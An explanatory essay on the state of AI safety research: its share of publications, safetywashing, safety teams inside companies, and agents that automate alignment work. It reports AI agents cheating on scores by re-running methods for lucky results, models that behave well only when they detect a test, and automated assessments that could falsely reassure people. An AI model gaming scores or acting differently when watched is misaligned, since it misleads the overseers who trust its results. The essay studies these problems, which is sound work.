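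Both counts leave out ordinary reliability research, the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. With a broader definition, *Brainrot* (2026) puts the share at about 12% of papers at top conferences in 2025. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported an older estimate from Georgetown University, which covered AI papers of every kind from 2017 to 2022. Effort can also be measured in computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

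This growth has not yet brought much published work on the dangers people cite when warning of catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, 28 were mainly about deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control a model that might work against its users. The classification is shaky, because *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 101 papers on the same four subjects at fewer conferences, though over more years. Even 101 papers would be less than 5% of Silva's count, but companies and nonprofits also publish much of this work outside conferences.

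A product team has little reason to fill the gap. If the clinic's assistant misses urgent messages, doctors will complain, and the company will lose customers until it fixes the fault. If the underlying model behaves well only when it detects a test, users may have nothing to complain about for years. Finding such a fault takes unusual skills, such as designing tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. It also takes a funder who will support researchers even if they find nothing, and a manager who won't reassign them when a product is late. These are good reasons to give some researchers their own budget and chain of command.

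Specialists no longer write most safety papers, however. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that five of nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many ordinary machine-learning researchers now work on safety, as Russell hoped. But interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the papers in Silva's count, so the wider interest has added little research on the rarest subjects.

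### What a separate field overlooks

Some safety specialists have also become isolated from researchers with useful knowledge. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods, according to the publication Transformer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, responds that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

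Silva's figures suggest that safety researchers are further removed from people who study AI's effects on society than from other machine-learning researchers. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Nearly 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. Such research would almost never reveal a problem such as nurses no longer reading unflagged messages.

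Silva's main concern is race. No safety paper in the count named Black communities in its title or abstract. In several studies, researchers have found that filters for toxic language harm people who write in African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem. Silva acknowledges that the result of the count is partly a matter of definition, because the study classified most research on bias as ethics from the start. But if a filter blocks a patient's harmless message to a clinic, a safety measure has caused the harm, and the people who design such filters need to know about it.

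The growth of safety research doesn't seem to have displaced ethics research. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers from 2020 to 2025, though its share at the general conferences fell to 4.2%.

### Safetywashing

A specialised field also needs a way to tell whether its work makes AI safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues scored dozens of AI models for general ability and checked how closely their results on common safety tests followed that score. Results on many of the tests followed it closely, and also rose with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

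One proposal is that safety research should mean work on goals that researchers can separate from general improvement. According to its *Research Projects* page, the Center for AI Safety follows a similar rule and doesn't pursue research that makes a model safer by making it more capable overall. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because ordinary developers will remove the faults that disappear as models improve, and specialists can concentrate on those that persist or get worse. It would be a bad definition of safety for a hospital, though, because patients don't care whether an AI that reads scans misses fewer tumours thanks to safety research or a better model.

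Safety tests still had serious problems in 2026. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and recommended borrowing established risk-management methods, including estimates of the probability of failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an audit in which alignment papers scored near zero for quantifying the remaining risk. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers are planning AI-human hybrid to prevent rogue models*, points out that regulators don't judge a drug safe in general. Researchers test it for a particular illness, dose and kind of patient. A specialist who knows only the model needs help from people who know the clinic to test the clinic's assistant this way.

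### From universities to companies

Safety research has moved out of universities along with AI development. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, which no computer science department can afford. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and they no longer disclose how long training took or how much data they used for several of the largest. An academic who wants to study the internals of the newest model generally has to work for the company that built it.

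The move is far from complete, since most conference research on safety still comes from outside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies had authors on about a tenth of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. In China, groups that study frontier AI safety are concentrated in universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

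Managers can reorganise a company's safety team whenever they like, even if the company has promised it resources. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, in May 2024, both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

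In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe (repeated in Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

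Merging safety with research could be what Russell has in mind. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may spot problems months before a separate team would. But the merger could also leave one executive to decide whether a failed test should delay a launch, with nobody of equal rank to object. Outsiders could judge the merger better if OpenAI disclosed who can still stop a release and how often they have done so.

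Microsoft's experience suggests what can go wrong when a company breaks up a specialist team. In 2020 it moved most of its ethics and society team, then about 30 people, into other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the seven or so who were left, according to the newsletter Platformer. A central office continued to write principles for responsible AI. But former members told Platformer that product staff often couldn't see how the principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them.

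### Software and aircraft

Computer security is a good model for AI because it relies on both specialists and ordinary programmers. In January 2002, after a series of damaging attacks, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers learned to find and fix weaknesses in their own code. It also kept its security specialists. Other companies employ people who only look for flaws. Google's Project Zero team, for example, typically gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

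Specialists and other developers achieve the most together when the specialists find a whole class of fault and give everyone else a way to avoid it. Security researchers had long known that many serious flaws came from errors in how programs use memory. Google's Android developers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent most such errors, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by these errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Ordinary programmers did most of this work, but they needed specialists to identify the problem and design the languages.

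Aviation shows why some of the specialists should come from outside. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had tested for that, but it took outside researchers who studied how people work with machines to point out that pilots could lose track of what the autopilot was doing. In 1992, for example, an Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute.

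Specialists inside a company can also come under pressure. American regulators let some Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on their behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI company that wants its safety team to be able to block a launch faces the same difficulty, because it also decides who on that team gets promoted.

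### When AI does the safety research

AI systems can now do some of the specialists' work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small AI model, such as deception, flattery or leaking private information. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models.

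For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

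The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten scored lower on this after training, and five lost around 10 points. The samples were too small to rule out chance, so these models passed the check for side effects. A clinic would want a better check, because an assistant that is more honest but fails to give patients the emergency number could still do harm.

These results are good news for anyone who wants every developer to take responsibility for safety. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in fees, so running five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, not counting the processors. A small medical company that could never hire a safety researcher could afford to reduce a known fault in its assistant.

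Agents need a test to improve on, so for unknown faults somebody has to think of the test first. People also have to check what the agents did. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method to get a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three such projects at Arcadia Impact, says each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a safety assessment that wrongly convinces people a dangerous system is safe.

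AI is much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the best model may have done little better than chance.

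The researchers' own judgment was less reliable than the 77% suggests. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised the agreement rate by keeping only confident judgments and pairs with a clear difference in score. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

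For now, AI reduces the need for specialists to invent fixes for known faults and increases the need for people who can find new faults and check the agents' work. It may also make those people harder to train. Young researchers usually learn to judge research by trying methods and seeing them fail, and a company that can run an AI agent for $4 an hour has less reason to pay a beginner to do that.
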